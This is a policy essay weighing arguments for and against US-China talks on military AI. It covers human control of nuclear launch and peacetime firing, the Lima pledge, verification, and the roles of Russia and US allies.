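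China's refusal to discuss reducing nuclear arsenals should matter less to talks on human control. Beijing argues that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, so equal cuts or ceilings would be unfair or would require it to stop building. A rule that a person must decide before a weapon fires applies in the same way to a country with 600 warheads and one with several thousand. Verification would make the difference in size matter again, because a smaller force depends more on secrecy to survive.

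### The case for talks on conventional military AI

Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler argued for including conventional weapons in a CNAS article of 4 May 2026, shortly before Trump went to Beijing. They wanted Trump first to reaffirm the Lima pledge and have experts work out what it requires in practice. The two countries would then discuss conventional systems through their revived military talks and might eventually agree on norms. Stokes and Remler consider military AI the most manageable part of the AI agenda because both governments want to avoid an accidental war. On other parts of the agenda, mistrust from COVID-19 and China's surveillance of dissidents complicates talks on misuse, and the two countries' companies compete for the same customers.

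Stokes and Remler answer two objections. To critics who say that diplomacy encourages Washington to accommodate Beijing, they reply that it also carries firm messages, and that a rival is easier to deter if it knows how the United States will respond to an action. Others say that an agreement would restrain the United States more than China. Stokes and Remler accept that China's record on the 2015 cyber agreement calls for vigilance, but argue that Washington's established policy on military AI lets its diplomats promote responsible conduct without limiting American capabilities.

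Their answer about accommodation is fairly convincing, at least for talks that promise little. It does not require trusting China, and Remler's own *Red Lines*, published a month later, calls Chinese AI a serious and growing threat. Former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) add that meetings let Washington see how China is developing AI and where it is vulnerable. Meetings also let China learn the same about the United States.

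Stokes and Remler's answer about unequal restraint is weaker. It works as long as the talks do not limit anything, but Stokes and Remler also hope for shared norms, and a norm that never limits a weapon will not prevent many accidents. American policy has also become less settled than they suggested. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to align all existing AI guidance with his strategy, and in a June memorandum Trump told the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomous weapons.

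### The case against

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations puts the objections most forcefully. McGuire led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, builds the argument in four steps:

1. China's government worries more about falling behind the United States than about AI accidents. It treats safety talks as a way to get American technology, and in Geneva its diplomats complained about chip controls to a team of American technical experts.
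2. The Lima pledge is "likely a class of one", because there is no other military use of AI whose advantages both governments would willingly give up.
3. Nobody could verify a wider agreement, and China would probably break it.
4. Washington should therefore tighten export controls until its lead grows from about eight months to 18 or 24. Beijing would then fear American AI enough to negotiate seriously, and would fear detection and punishment enough to comply.

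McGuire also points out that China has never been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial on nuclear weapons before the crisis, but they signed a hotline agreement and a partial test ban within nine months of it. On this view, Chinese leaders lack the experience that would make restraint seem urgent.

The second step is persuasive for swarms and targeting software, where the military advantages are large. It applies much less to a promise that a person will authorize fire during peacetime encounters, because both forces could still develop and deploy the same drones. McGuire's account of the Geneva talks is well informed but comes from one side, and it describes talks on AI in general, not a negotiation between armed forces.

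The fourth step is the most doubtful. China has refused to negotiate reductions in nuclear weapons because it is behind, and it could refuse again if the American lead in AI grows. The Soviet Union accepted limits on its long-range missiles in 1972, after it had largely caught up. McGuire could reply that Beijing would have more to fear from superior American AI than from a larger American nuclear arsenal, since it can already deter a nuclear attack with a few hundred warheads. Neither argument has been tested on AI. Waiting for an 18-month lead would leave the two forces without rules in the meantime.

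The R Street Institute supports talks but opposes binding limits, arguing that two earlier treaties put the countries that complied at a disadvantage. In 1922 five powers agreed to limit their battleships. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934 and built without restriction, while the others had planned their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union secretly violated the 1972 ban on biological weapons.

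Both examples are weaker evidence against arms agreements than they seem. The naval treaty required two years' notice of withdrawal, so Japan's rivals had warning. The United States gave up its offensive biological program in 1969, before the convention existed, so it did not stop because of a promise from Moscow. R Street's argument is still a good reason to avoid permanent limits on weapons that neither side can inspect, but it is a weak objection to a rule about firing in peacetime, which a country could drop as soon as it caught the other breaking it.

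### Whether principles or military talks should come first

Sun Chenghao advises deepening shared principles before starting substantive military talks. Stokes and Remler prefer nearly the opposite order, in which experts and officers work through practical cases first and move toward norms later. Sun argues that nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities are too sensitive for mutual openness in the near term, that verification is difficult, and that the two sides lack strategic trust. For now, Sun would widen support for the nuclear principle and leave risk assessment, ethical norms and crisis decision-making to unofficial experts.

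Agreeing on principles before holding practical talks suits Beijing. China can join general statements without revealing anything about the PLA, and it may have more weaknesses to hide because it has less combat experience with AI. But this order is also realistic, since the Lima pledge came after officials had held only one meeting on AI. However, a principle can stay unchanged for years without practical talks. Nearly two years passed after Lima before the two governments held another formal dialogue on AI.

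Chinese experts do not all agree on the order. Qi wants regular channels for discussing military AI and would make it a core issue in security talks, on a par with nuclear weapons. Otherwise, Qi warns, the two countries could "win the race but lose security". Qi says that unofficial dialogues have had a real effect on policy, but that the next step is to overcome bureaucratic barriers so that their findings inform military decisions. Sun's approach depends on that step because it leaves much of the work to unofficial experts.

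The two approaches could be combined to cover peacetime military encounters. The presidents would state a short principle, as Sun recommends, and officers who already discuss safety at sea would work out how it applies to drones. This would avoid nuclear forces and targeting software, where secrecy matters most. Skeptics in Washington who accept talks but reject treaties would also have less to object to.

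### Russia and America's allies

Two earlier agreements between Washington and Moscow suggest that a two-country limit survives more easily when it covers only how the two countries treat each other. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles limited what they could own and use against anyone. The United States left it in 2019, mainly because Russia had violated it, but American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was building the missiles the treaty banned. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea covered only the two countries' conduct toward each other, and China's absence did not weaken it.

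The same difference separates the proposals for AI.

| Commitment | Would it hold if other countries stayed outside? |
|---|---|
| No AI-started attacks on each other's nuclear command | Probably, but another country's intrusion could look like a breach |
| A human order before firing on each other's forces in peacetime | Yes between the two, with a gap for allies' drones |
| Human confirmation of AI warnings of attack | Probably, since each country benefits from checking its own warnings |
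| Human approval for every lethal strike | Doubtful, because both forces also prepare to fight others |
| A ban on autonomous weapons | Very unlikely |

Russia matters most for the last two. Its troops are using drones in Ukraine, and in Geneva it reportedly opposed even the word "negotiate". According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. American officials could cite Russia as the reason for leaving a bilateral ban, even if China complied. China would have a similar concern about India and Japan.

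On nuclear launch, by contrast, Russia is the obvious country to add, because the other four recognized nuclear powers have all committed in some form to human control. Sun wants to bring in the other nuclear powers and suggests taking the principle to the UN as well. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said after Shenzhen that the three governments would keep coordinating at working level, so they could discuss the principle there. But Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the Shenzhen declaration, which suggests that Russia might not keep a commitment it signed.

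America's allies are another obstacle. If a Japanese patrol drone running American software fired on a Chinese ship near disputed islands, nobody would have broken the pledge, because Japan has not joined it. But Beijing might suspect Washington of using an ally to avoid its own promise. The two governments could address this by promising not to help others do what the pledge forbids. Washington would then have to restrict the weapons it sells to Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan, and those governments would object to a limit that China had negotiated without them.

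Renshaw and Hunnicutt report that the Shenzhen meeting raised new questions among US allies about Trump's closeness to Xi and Putin, and European leaders gathered in Berlin the same day. Washington could reassure its allies by showing them a draft of the pledge beforehand and inviting them to accept the same rule for their own forces. Many have endorsed the American declaration on responsible military AI and would probably find a rule about peacetime firing easy to accept. Beijing might find their participation harder to accept, because a pledge that Japan and the Philippines had also signed would no longer be an agreement between two equal powers.
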